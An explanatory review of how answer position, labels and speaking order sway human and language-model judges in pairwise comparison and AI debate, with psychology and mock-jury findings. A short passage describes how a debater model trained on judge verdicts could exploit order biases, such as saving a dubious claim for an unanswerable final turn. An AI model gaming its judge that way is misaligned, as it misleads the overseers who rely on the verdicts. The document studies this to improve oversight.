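# Speaker order and position effects in debate and pairwise answer judging

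## How order can enter a verdict

Speaker order and position effects are changes in a judge's decision caused by which answer or speaker came first or last, rather than by which was better. The judge may be a person, such as a juror, a debating adjudicator or someone paid to compare two chatbot replies. Increasingly it is a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. Order can affect the verdict of either kind of judge in several ways that are easy to confuse.

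### Comparing answers and judging debates

In pairwise judging, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. The usual alternative is to score each answer separately, but small differences in wording can change those scores. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason direct comparison is popular. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge.

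AI debate adds advocates for the answers being judged. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to supervise systems that know more than whoever is checking them. Two models receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A judge who could never have found the flaw in an answer may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim is true as an empirical question, and the answer may vary by setting.

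Debate experiments need a judge who knows less than the debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters could show the judge short verified quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) instead used weaker language models as judges, to stand in for people overseeing a system more capable than themselves.

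Verdicts of both sorts are used to build rankings. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran tournaments between debaters and converted the judge's choices into Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. A careless schedule can let order effects distort such a ranking. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) describes a tournament that paired candidates in list order, so the candidate at the top always appeared in the first slot and the candidate at the bottom always in the second. If the judge favours one slot, a candidate's ranking in that tournament depends partly on its place in the list.

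The other use is training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model's verdicts become the reward, and training makes the winning kind of output more likely. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train debaters this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They describe the main hazard as the model learning to exploit systematic errors in its judge, and they use word limits to contain the judge's bias towards long critiques. A model could also learn to exploit errors tied to order. If one system's answers always appear in the position the judge favours, the reward trains the new model to write like that system, whether or not it writes well. A debater that always speaks last could learn to save a dubious claim for its final turn, when its opponent can no longer respond.

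### Two finished answers

Suppose two answers compete to explain why a lake freezes from the top down. The density answer, which is the right one, is that water is densest at about 4 °C, so colder water floats and freezes at the surface. The cold-air answer is that the surface loses heat first because it touches the cold air. This is true but incomplete, because in most liquids the chilled layer would sink.

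Suppose the judge reads the density answer first, labelled A, then the cold-air answer, labelled B, and picks the density answer. We can't tell why from this verdict alone. The judge might have judged well. It might have a position bias, which is a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place, first or second, regardless of content. It might have a label preference, which is a tendency to favour the name attached to an answer, here the letter A. Or it might have been unsure and picked the right answer by luck.

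Judging the answers again with their positions swapped separates a preference for an answer from a preference for a slot. *The Format is the Filter* shows this with arithmetic. Let *q* be the judge's margin for the density answer on its merits, and *b* the margin for whichever answer is in the first slot. The first slot wins by *q* + *b* when the density answer is first, and by −*q* + *b* when it is second. Half the sum of these two margins is *b*, and half their difference is *q*.

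This assumes that *b* is the same in both orders and adds to the merits, which may not be true. A cruder check avoids the assumption by putting the same response in both slots. Because the texts are identical, a steady preference has to come from the slot or its label.

That "or" matters, because the ordinary exchange of texts changes two things at once. If the first slot always carries the letter A, each text gets a new place and a new letter together. Li and colleagues set out the four possible arrangements, which for the lake question look like this:

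| Arrangement | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: density | B: cold air |
| 2 | B: cold air | A: density |
| 3 | A: cold air | B: density |
| 4 | B: density | A: cold air |

Between arrangements 1 and 2, the texts swap places but keep their letters, so a systematic change of winner points to position bias. Between 1 and 4, the texts swap letters but keep their places, which exposes label preference. The usual swap, from 1 to 3, changes both place and letter, so it can't distinguish a judge that always picks the first text from one that always picks A. It can also miss both biases, because a pull towards the first place and an equal pull towards the letter B would cancel out, making the judge look unbiased.

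Labels can also be numbers, words or symbols. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, try several pairs of names for the two sides of a debate, including A and B, 1 and −1, and Pro and Con, because some names suggest a rank or a sequence. Terms vary a good deal between papers. Liu, Liu and He call label preference "lexical bias" and keep "order bias" for a tendency to favour the side that closes the debate. For multiple-choice tests, *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) tries to isolate the effect of the label by replacing the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, then shuffling the symbols.

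The remaining possibility is that the judge is inconsistent and names a different winner when given the same question, texts, order and labels a second time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and people change their minds. It is worth repeating the identical prompt to check for this before blaming order. A judge that is close to undecided about the lake will sometimes switch winners between two orders by chance alone, so the flip rate, which counts such switches, reflects inconsistency as well as bias.

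In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues ask the judge about each debate eight times and reward each debater with its share of the votes. Averaging reduces the effect of variation in the judge's answers. But all eight votes are on the same transcript in the same order, so a bias towards a position in that transcript would remain in the average.

### Speakers who answer each other

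In a debate, order can affect the speeches as well as the judge. The extent depends on the format, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) distinguish two. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round's speech at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. In a sequential debate, the side that goes second in a round also sees what its opponent has just written.

In simultaneous debate, the debaters write their speeches at the same time, but the judge still reads one speech before the other, so position bias can arise in both simultaneous and turn-based formats. In that 2024 study, for example, the debater named Alice always appears above the debater named Bob. Some designs combine the two formats. Michael and colleagues have the debaters write their opening statements simultaneously and then take turns. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026)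 uses simultaneous speeches, but one side is a critic who has already seen the answer under dispute.

Suppose the lake debate is sequential and the density side opens. The cold-air side reads the opening, drops the weak point about the surface cooling first, and argues that autumn wind stirs the lake so thoroughly that layers sorted by density never last. If the cold-air side had opened, it would have had no particular reason to mention wind, and the density side could have replied at once that chilled water normally sinks. A speaking-order effect is a change in who wins caused by who actually spoke first, including any effect of the resulting changes in the arguments. Detecting it requires rerunning the debate with the other side opening.

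Last-word advantage is the narrower gain a side gets when its opponent cannot answer its final speech. If the point about wind comes in the closing speech, the judge never hears the natural reply that ice tends to form on calm nights. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes the second speaker in a sequential debate as having one extra opportunity to attack and a final word that nobody can directly refute. In a simultaneous debate, neither side can answer the other's closing speech, so both share the disadvantage.

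The test for a last-word advantage is to remove the final speech and see whether the verdict changes. Irving and colleagues suggested a similar test in 2018, asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, but their purpose was broader. They proposed it as a check on whether the debate has converged, which it has not if each new statement still changes the judge's opinion at the end. In one of their comparisons, Elasky and colleagues remove all the rebuttals, so the judge sees only the opening positions.

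Such cuts are hard to interpret. Removing a speech also removes its arguments, and the argument about wind might have moved the judge even if the other side had replied to it. Removing the last speech also gives the other side the last word. Adding a speech likewise changes who speaks last. The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues includes one format that ends with the critic and another that gives the original speaker a rebuttal, so in the longer format the original speaker goes unanswered. A changed verdict therefore shows that the speech mattered, but it takes further comparisons to show that it mattered *because* nobody could answer it.

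### Reordering a text and rerunning a debate

Two separately written answers to the lake question make equal sense in either order. So do longer arguments if their writers worked independently. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes a condition in which two experts each produce a five-turn argument independently, and the judge sees the pair in random order. A judge can also read the speeches within a simultaneous round in either order, since neither replies to the other. Khan and colleagues use this property by having their model judges read each debate twice, once in the original order and once with the debaters swapped.

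The order of speeches in a sequential debate can't be swapped coherently, because the judge would read a rebuttal before the argument it answers. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues therefore swapped the arguments only in simultaneous debates, and alternated which side opened in sequential ones.

Rerunning a debate with the other side opening is a different experiment from swapping the order of finished texts. A swap keeps every word the same, so if the winner changes, the cause is either the new order or inconsistency in the judge. A rerun produces new speeches, which differ partly because the debaters spoke in a different order and partly because a language model seldom writes the same speech twice. Separating the effect of order from this random variation takes many reruns. Kenton and colleagues note in a footnote to their 2024 paper that they and Khan's group both evaluated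 debates in "both orders", but Khan's group kept the same debates and changed only the presentation, while their own study generated new debates for the reverse order.

In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues noted that going first might be either an advantage or a handicap. They listed some remedies. Both sides could move simultaneously, although the game might be noisier or harder to learn. The same pair could debate twice, swapping roles the second time, but the judge would have to take in twice as much material before deciding who did better overall. Or the judge could give the disadvantaged side extra points, like those the second player receives in Go, if there is a way to get finely graded scores from a judge of arguments.

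In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose simultaneous speeches to avoid favouring the second speaker. This removes the second speaker's extra reply, but the judge still reads one side first, so the researchers also presented every debate a second time with the order of the arguments swapped in each round.

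## When people favour what they hear first or last

Psychologists have tested how the order of arguments affects people for about a century. People can't hear the same two arguments fresh twice, so most experiments give one group the case for and then the case against, give another group the reverse, and compare the two groups' judgments. This shows whether order changes the average judgment, but not which people would have decided differently. A swap test on a language model can show which individual judgments change, because the model can read the second version with no memory of the first.

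Primacy and recency are the extra influence of whatever comes first or last, respectively. Researchers have repeatedly found both effects, and most theories in the field are attempts to predict when one, the other or neither will occur.

### A law with too many exceptions

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund gave people arguments on both sides of disputed questions. The arguments presented first had more effect on their final position, and Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". Cromwell (1950), in *The Relative Effect on Audience Attitude*, compared two opposed speeches delivered in a row and found the reverse, with the second speech shifting the audience more.

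Research on how people form impressions of one another has found more support for primacy. Solomon Asch found in 1946 that a description opening with a person's good qualities left a better impression than the same adjectives in reverse. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, a teaching text, first impressions tend to dominate when we judge people, while presentations can produce strong recency effects. One plausible reason for primacy is that the adjectives all describe one person, so an early word affects how people interpret the later ones. "Critical" sounds like a virtue after "intelligent" and a fault after "envious". Two rival answers to a question don't affect each other's interpretation in quite the same way.

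In 1957 Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale published a book on order effects, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. By then, as Smith recounts in *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies had found primacy, others recency, and others no order effect. Hovland's group suspected that commitment played a part, because someone who states an opinion after hearing one side may be reluctant to change it after hearing the other. If so, an experimenter who asks for opinions between the two sides could be creating some of the primacy that the experiment reports.

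### Forgetting and the timing of the verdict

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell argued in 1959 that timing determines whether people favour what they hear first or last. They edited the transcript of a damages case over a defective vaporizer into two long blocks, one with everything supporting the plaintiff and the other with everything supporting the defendant. They then varied the time between the blocks and the time between the second block and the verdict. Each gap was either zero or one week, which made four conditions.

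The prediction depends on two assumptions. One is that going first gives a side a small, lasting advantage, because its case interferes with how people take in the opposing one. The other is that people forget quickly at the start, then more slowly. For example, a block of evidence might have a weight of 1.0 when fresh, 0.9 by the time the other side has finished speaking, 0.5 after a week and 0.4 after two weeks, and the side heard first might get a permanent bonus of 0.1. These numbers are hypothetical, but the last column gives the actual results.

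| Gap between sides | Gap before verdict | Weight of side heard first | Weight of side heard second | What Miller and Campbell found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 1.0 | No order effect |
| None | One week | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.5 | Primacy |
| One week | None | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 1.0 | Recency |
| One week | One week | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.5 | No order effect |

If the two sides speak back to back and the verdict comes a week later, both cases have faded by about the same amount, so the small advantage of going first decides the result. If the sides speak a week apart and the verdict follows immediately, the first case has faded while the second is still fresh, which easily outweighs that advantage. If there is a week between the sides and another before the verdict, the first case is still older, but forgetting has slowed by then, so the extra week makes little difference.

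It would be easy to make too much of this fit, since I could have picked other weights that miss.

The table shows only that one forgetting curve and a small head start are enough to produce all four outcomes. Memory turned out to be a weaker explanation than the theory requires. When a week separated the two sides, people remembered much more of the side they had just heard, according to LibreTexts. But in the condition that produced primacy, Miller and Campbell found that what people retained did not account for the change in attitude. Smith also concludes from the wider literature that how much people remember of a message poorly predicts how far it persuades them.

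Someone who reads both sides of a debate in one sitting and votes straight away fits the condition in the top row of the table, where Miller and Campbell found no order effect.

### Involvement and expectations

People also differ in which message they favour when the timing is the same for everyone. In 1994 Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener varied how much an issue mattered personally to their readers. Involved readers were swayed more by the first message (primacy), and uninvolved readers by the second (recency). Haugtvedt and Wegener argue that people who think hard about the first message form a firm opinion, which helps them find fault with the second, whereas people who aren't thinking hard form no such opinion, so the second message counts for more.

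Smith reports that Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found both primacy and recency shrinking as people felt more responsible for a decision, whereas Haugtvedt and Wegener found more primacy among readers who were involved in the issue. The results may differ because people who care about an issue can settle on a view early, while people who expect to justify a verdict have a reason to wait for all the evidence.

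Some order effects may come from ordinary assumptions about how people communicate. The three studies in *Inferring the importance of arguments* (2003) found that arguments had most influence where readers expected the most important ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave readers less reason to apply that expectation. Telling human judges that the order is random may therefore be an easy precaution.

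### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, tries to predict the direction from the way people form the judgment. It represents belief in a claim as a number *S* between 0 and 1, which the judge adjusts as each item of evidence arrives. The item has a strength *s*, between −1 and +1. For an item in favour of the claim, the adjustment is

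new *S* = *S* + β(1 − *S*)*s*

and for an item against it,

new *S* = *S* + α*Ss*

where α and β, also between 0 and 1, are the judge's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. The important terms are (1 − *S*) and *S*, which measure the room left for belief to move. Good news can do little for a belief already close to 1, and bad news has a long way to pull it down. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

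For example, a judge with full sensitivity (α = β = 1) might start at 0.5 and meet two items of equal and opposite strength, +0.6 and −0.6. If the positive item comes first, belief rises by 0.6 of the remaining distance to 1, from 0.5 to 0.8. The negative item then removes 0.6 of that 0.8, leaving 0.32. If the negative item comes first, belief falls to 0.2, and the positive item then adds 0.6 of the remaining 0.8, for a final belief of 0.68. In both orders, the judge ends up leaning towards the item that came last.

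The gap of 0.36 is the product of the two strengths, 0.6 × 0.6, whatever the starting belief. Lower sensitivity shrinks the gap, to 0.09 when α and β are both 0.5. When both items point the same way, the gap is zero. Starting from 0.5, items of +0.6 and +0.3 lead to 0.86 in either order, because each removes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1.

A reasoner who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order. The belief-adjustment model predicts that order affects people's conclusions only when the evidence is mixed, at least if they judge step by step.

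Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts primacy when people hear a short, simple series and give a single judgment at the end. They anchor on the first item, then make one adjustment for all the others combined. The model also predicts primacy for long series, because attention flags and later items have less effect. For complex material, it predicts recency even with a single final judgment, because people find it hard to hold everything in mind and instead update as they go or rely on the most recent items.

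### Testing the model

*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes a study by George Bergus and colleagues in which 315 physicians estimated the probability that a woman had an infection. Based on her complaint alone, their average estimate was 0.67. One group then received her history and physical examination, which raised the average to 0.78, followed by the laboratory results, which lowered it to 0.51. The other group received the laboratory results first, which lowered the average to 0.44, and then the history and examination, which raised it to 0.59.

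Assuming full sensitivity, the figures from the group that saw the laboratory results last imply strengths of about +0.33 for the history and examination and −0.35 for the laboratory results. Putting those strengths into the model in the other order gives 0.44, then 0.63, compared with the physicians' averages of 0.44 and 0.59. The model therefore predicts the direction correctly and the intermediate step almost exactly, but it overstates the final order effect, giving about 12 percentage points instead of 8. This is only a rough check because it treats the average of many physicians as one person's judgement.

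A model can fit the data well even if its proposed mechanism is wrong. Jennifer Trueblood and Jerome Busemeyer proposed a rival model based on the mathematics of quantum probability, without making any claim about the physics of the brain. In their model, taking in one item changes the point of view from which a person assesses the next, so reversing the items changes the final judgment. They tested it on 291 people judging fictitious criminal cases, using weak and strong arguments for each side and presenting the sides in both orders. Their model fitted better than two earlier models of order effects with the same number of parameters.

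The basic prediction of recency for inconsistent evidence has held up well. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports this effect, and reports that it was stronger when the items differed more in value, as the product rule implies. Training people on the task did not remove the effect.

Practice with feedback didn't remove the recency effect either. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, had 40 students identify planes on a simulated naval radar as friendly or hostile. The students had two clues, whether the plane was on a commercial route and whether it identified itself as commercial by radio. Each student saw the clues in one fixed order for 50 trials, with feedback after every decision, and learned most of the underlying frequencies. After training, when a plane was off the commercial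 routes but claimed to be commercial, they rated it friendlier if the radio claim came last. Decisions during training also showed some recency, but it was statistically clear for only one of the two combinations of conflicting clues.

Much of the other evidence comes from accounting. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to auditors, who collect evidence piece by piece, and *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviewed work of this kind. Expertise does not obviously protect against order effects. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that presentation order affected experienced tax professionals, while the client's preference did not. The reverse was true for inexperienced professionals.

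### Reordering the evidence in a trial

Researchers have found both primacy and recency effects in mock-juror experiments, in which volunteers read a case and give a verdict. Participants in Donald Pennington's 1982 study gave more guilty verdicts when the incriminating witnesses came first, a primacy effect. Norman Anderson found recency in 1959 when participants gave a judgment after each piece of evidence, and Adrian Furnham repeated that result in 1986. In 2005, Kristi Costabile and Stanley Klein found more guilty verdicts when a critical piece of evidence came from the last witness rather than the first.

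The studies in *The effect of evidence order on jurors’ verdicts* (2021) varied the position of strong and weak evidence. Participants read about a homicide trial with two strong and two weak items of evidence, and voted guilty more often when the final item was strong. In one version the fingerprints were strong evidence and the DNA was weak, and in another this was reversed, so a preference for one kind of evidence doesn't explain the result. A further study used a different trial and six items to look for primacy, but again found only recency.

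This result doesn't quite fit the belief-adjustment model as described above. If the weak items still pointed towards guilt, all the evidence was on the same side and its order shouldn't have mattered. Recency makes more sense if jurors were averaging the strength of the items. A weak item at the end would then lower their impression of the whole case, even though it logically added to the evidence of guilt.

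Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested whether the effect depends on when jurors give their judgments. They wrote a case with four items of evidence for each side, loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose murder convictions were overturned on appeal in 2003. Some of the 159 participants judged the probability of guilt after every item, and the rest only after each set of four.

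People who judged the evidence item by item put the final probability of guilt at 0.67 on average when the prosecution evidence came last and 0.48 when the defence evidence came last. Their verdicts shifted in the same direction. Order made no reliable difference for people who judged whole sets of evidence. This second result contradicts Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction that people favour later evidence under either method when the material is complex, although Qiao and Lagnado say their case may not have been demanding enough to produce the effect.

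In a second experiment, 93 people judged the opening set item by item and the closing set as a whole. The averages were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, not a statistically reliable difference. The researchers conclude that recency appears only when people process the *later* evidence item by item. That may be right, but the experiment was small. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval from about 4 points of primacy to 15 points of recency, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

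Participants who judged item by item also updated roughly as Bayes' rule required, given their own estimates of how likely each item would be if the defendant were guilty or innocent. This suggests that the order effect probably arises mainly when people decide how strong an item is, rather than from faulty arithmetic when they update. The same item may look stronger after several that point the other way.

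### Arguments for and against in one message

Recent research on two-sided messages, which argue for a position but acknowledge some arguments against it, also suggests that asking for judgments along the way matters. Three experiments with 1,124 supporters of homeopathy used two pieces of information. One described individual studies that seemed to show homeopathy working, and the other gave the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, everyone who read both pieces rated the trustworthiness of homeopathy research after each one.

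When people gave those ratings between the two pieces, putting the consensus last rather than first raised the share who said at the end that homeopathy doesn't work. The difference was 16 percentage points in the first experiment, 15 in the second and 18 in a preregistered replication. The replication also included groups who gave no rating between the pieces. For them, the order made no significant difference, and the estimate was 3 points in the opposite direction.

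The design can't distinguish between two explanations. The rating may have made people process the information step by step, which is when the belief-adjustment model predicts recency. Or it may have created a commitment. Someone who has just read favourable studies and called the research trustworthy can't easily dismiss the same research when its later findings are unfavourable. Hovland's group had the same mechanism in mind, but the result here was the opposite because people had committed to trusting the source, not to the conclusion.

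The Sally Clark experiment doesn't fit neatly with this. Participants who judged whole sets of evidence also gave a judgment after the first side and before the second, but they showed no order effect. Asking for any opinion midway is evidently not enough to produce one, and what people give an opinion about may matter.

Not every recent experiment supports putting the challenging material last. Mengran Xu and Richard Petty found in 2024 that a message made people more open to an opposing view when it acknowledged their own position at the end. They measured openness, though, and people can become more open to a view without adopting it.

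### Choosing between two AI answers

Research on persuasion offers little direct evidence on how people compare two chatbot replies. None of these experiments measured how often people pick the left-hand reply over the right-hand one, or the upper over the lower, so their figures can't be assumed to apply. People comparing two replies on a screen can reread either one, so forgetting should matter less than it does after two long speeches. They also usually choose once, at the end, without rating the first reply before seeing the second.

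Both features suggest a modest effect, but other influences could replace the ones they remove. A tired rater might read the first reply closely and skim the second. Another might assume that the better reply comes first. Such habits could favour different positions and cancel out across a group, so an even split between left and right wouldn't show that individual raters were unbiased.

### Direction and size

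When evidence conflicts, the best single predictor of whether people favour what they hear first (primacy) or last (recency) is whether they update their judgment after each item, which makes recency more likely. A long gap between the two sides also favours recency, while a long wait before the verdict favours primacy. Involvement is harder to use as a guide because it can lead people either to form an opinion early or to weigh everything more carefully.

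In the studies that found recency in probability judgments, reversing the order moved the average by 8 percentage points for the physicians and 19 for the mock jurors who judged item by item. The jurors' average odds of guilt rose from slightly below even to about two to one, a factor of 2.2, while the physicians' odds changed by a factor of 1.4. These shifts compare one order with its reverse, so the bias towards a single position is about half as large, or roughly 4 percentage points for the physicians and 10 for the jurors.

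Enide Maegherman and colleagues found in 2022 that order affected how likely people thought guilt was, but not how often they convicted. A shift in belief changes a verdict only if it moves someone across the line between guilty and not guilty, so order should affect verdicts most in close cases, which are also the cases experimenters tend to write. All of these experiments changed the order of the material but not the material itself, so their figures leave out any effect of a speaker hearing the other side and answering it.

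## What the last speaker gains

The closing speaker in a live debate can gain in three ways, and only one of them is recency.

The first advantage is that the last speaker has already heard the opponent's case. If the density side speaks last in the lake debate, it knows its opponent has relied on the surface losing heat first, and it can spend the whole speech explaining why chilled liquid normally sinks. If it spoke first, it would have to guess which objections were coming and might waste time on some that never came.

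The closing speaker also makes claims that the opponent has no chance to challenge, so the judge can't learn anything from the opponent's silence. Suppose half of the surprising claims in a debate are true, and opponents leave 90% of the true ones unchallenged but only 30% of the false ones. If an opponent could have challenged a claim and didn't, the probability that it is true rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The same claim in a closing speech stays at 50% because the opponent couldn't reply, so a judge who still assigns it 75% is too confident in it. The probability may even be below 50%, since a speaker who expects no reply has less reason to be careful.

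Finally, the judge may remember the closing speech best. This recency effect could help the closing side even if that side wrote its speech before the debate and every claim in it had already survived a challenge.

Format changes affect these advantages differently. A transcript that the judge can reread should reduce the effect of memory, but not of hindsight or untested claims. Simultaneous closing speeches remove hindsight about the final round but still leave claims untested.

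Knowing what the other side has presented can be valuable by itself. In *The order of presentation in trials*, D'Agostino and Seidmann (2022) analyse a trial as a game in which both sides can call the same witnesses, who cannot lie. They prove that a litigant may prefer to go second but can never prefer to go first. The judge or jury may also want a particular litigant to go first, but only if each litigant would rather go second.

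### When the advantage is a bias

It is tempting to call any last-word advantage a bias. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Other things being equal, a side wins more often when it speaks last.
2. A coin toss or a fixed rule decides who speaks last, so a side's position is no evidence that it is right.
3. If something that is no evidence of who is right changes the verdict, the judge is biased.
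4. So a judge who favours the last speaker is biased.

The first premise is empirical, and the second is true of any debate that assigns the speaking order at random. The third is weak because speaking last changes what a side says, and what it says can be very good evidence that it is right, even though speaking last is not itself evidence.

Suppose two sides are debating why lakes freeze from the top down, and the side that credits contact with cold air has persuaded the judge. The side that credits water's density then closes by pointing out that in most liquids the chilled layer would sink, so contact with the air can't be the whole explanation, and the judge changes sides. If the density side had spoken first, it might not have thought to raise this point, and the cold-air side might have won. The verdict depends on the order, but the judge followed the best available evidence both times.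 Discounting the closing speech to correct for its position would have left the judge with the wrong answer.

Suppose the cold-air side closes with its claim that autumn wind keeps the lake mixed. The density side could have answered in one sentence, but it has no speech left, and the judge picks the wrong answer. This may not be the judge's fault. A judge who treated the claim as untested could still reasonably have found it convincing, in which case the debate ended one speech too early. But if the judge took the lack of a reply as a sign that there was no good reply, the judge was biased.

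A better third premise would be that a judge is biased if speaker order changes the verdict by more than the resulting difference in evidence justifies. By this standard, a judge is always biased when giving a speech extra weight just because it is fresh in memory, but not when swayed by a well-aimed reply. A judge swayed by an untested claim may be biased, depending on how much they discounted the claim for being untested.

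Judges can't always tell which of the two lake debates they are judging, because both end with a fact that nobody has disputed. It helps if they can check the fact themselves. A judge who knows some physics can confirm that chilled liquids usually sink, but may not know how long wind keeps a lake mixed. This suggests that the last word is most dangerous when the judge knows much less than the debaters, which is the situation AI debate is meant for.

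### Glazer and Rubinstein's model

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) use a very small debate to work out how much weight a judge should give a reply when the debaters don't have time to say everything. The question being debated has five aspects, each favouring one side, and the judge wants to choose the side favoured by at least three. Both debaters know which side each aspect favours, but the judge doesn't. Debaters cannot lie, and can only mention aspects that favour their own side.

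Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two arguments in total, since three would make the problem trivial because the listener could ask one debater to produce three favourable aspects. The listener chooses a rule in advance for deciding who wins, aiming to make as few mistakes as possible across the 32 ways the five aspects could turn out.

Under the best rule for each format, the listener makes four mistakes if one debater presents both arguments, five if each debater presents one simultaneously, and three if one debater speaks and the other replies. So letting someone speak second can help a listener who uses a good rule.

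A bad rule would be very costly. Imagine a listener who lets any true reply defeat the opening argument. The second speaker then loses only if all five aspects favour the first, so the second speaker wins in 31 of the 32 cases, 15 of them wrongly. One of the best rules is much pickier about replies:

| First speaker mentions | Second speaker wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 |
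| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or 4 |

Suppose aspects 1, 2 and 4 favour the first speaker, who opens with aspect 1. The second speaker can truthfully reply with aspect 3 or aspect 5, but neither is a good enough answer to aspect 1, so the first speaker rightly wins. If only aspects 1 and 5 favour the first speaker, the second speaker can answer aspect 1 with aspect 2, or aspect 5 with aspect 4, and rightly wins whichever one the first speaker opens with. Across all 32 cases, the first speaker wins 17 and the second wins 15, so having the last word is no advantage under this rule.

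The rule works because the listener can also infer from a reply which arguments the speaker couldn't make. If the second speaker answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, the listener can infer that aspect 2 was not available. Aspects 1 and 2 must then favour the first speaker, who is right in three of the four remaining cases. If the second speaker replies with aspect 2 instead, the first speaker's chance of being right is only one in five. That figure also reflects the first speaker's choice of aspect 1, because a first speaker with an unanswerable argument would have used it. The listener should therefore reach opposite verdicts in the two debates, even though each side makes one true argument in both and all the aspects count equally.

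Under the rule in the table, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 defeats the other, so whichever comes first wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has some pair of arguments like this. If a researcher tested a judge by swapping the two arguments and comparing the verdicts, the judge would seem biased towards the first position, even though it was using the best rule available.

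People seem to think that some replies fit an argument better than others. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine arguing over which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the student could reply with the report on either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% chose Wednesday's, although it was no more informative than Thursday's. In a similar question about education in the world's capitals, 78% of 62 students thought Brussels was the best reply to Amsterdam, from a list that also included Mexico City, Manila and Cairo. Because the students were choosing what to say, these results show what they expected to persuade a listener, not what would persuade one.

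The model's advantage for replies is also fragile, because no real judge is likely to use the rule in the table. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a more natural rule for the five cities, which requires the second speaker to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region. Under this rule the judge makes seven mistakes, more than when one debater makes all the arguments.

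They also mention a format with no mistakes. The first speaker lists three aspects that supposedly favour their side, and the second speaker wins only by proving that one of them does not. The last speaker only has to check a definite claim, but the proof must be genuine. The model excludes false evidence, so it doesn't show how a judge should handle the claim about the wind.

### Reordering the two sides at trial

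A last-word advantage could arise in trials, where one side must speak last. In the United States, the prosecution usually makes both the first opening statement and the last closing argument. In *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, Lawson (1968) reviewed the experiments to see whether order was likely to affect jurors. He noted that primacy occurs only under certain conditions. According to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* (2022), he still thought it could be predicted fairly confidently in jury trials, and he reported that warning people about first impressions had some success in reducing it.

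Four years later, Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli found mainly the opposite. They varied which side presented its evidence first, and whether each side's arguments ran from weak to strong or from strong to weak. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, report that three of that study's four conditions showed significant recency, meaning that what was heard later had more influence. Costabile and Klein's 2005 result also supports a recency effect.

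Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that the earlier experiments did not simulate courtroom procedure well enough. He found a primacy effect in an experiment that kept the structure of a criminal trial but varied the order of witnesses and testimony. The disagreement may therefore come from how closely each experiment reproduced a real trial, though the studies differed in other ways too.

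In experiments by Engel and colleagues, participants read about an employee accused of stealing from a company safe, seeing each piece of evidence only once. In the first experiment, with 221 people, 32% convicted when the defence evidence came last, compared with 40% when the two sides' evidence alternated. The difference in verdicts was not statistically significant, but the difference in estimated probability of guilt was.

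The second experiment had 332 participants and added a condition in which the prosecution evidence came last. The researchers asked some participants for a provisional opinion halfway through. In that group, 33% convicted when the defence evidence came last, 45% when the evidence was mixed and 58% when the prosecution evidence came last. Among the other participants, the rates estimated from the regression were about 28%, 41% and 55%. Moving the prosecution evidence from first to last roughly tripled the odds of conviction in both groups.

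That is a large effect, but like the other results from fixed material, it is not evidence about rebuttals, because neither hindsight nor unanswered claims played a part. The effect could reflect how early evidence changes people's reading of later evidence, as well as how well they remember it. Real closing arguments also follow days or weeks of testimony, which might weaken the effect.

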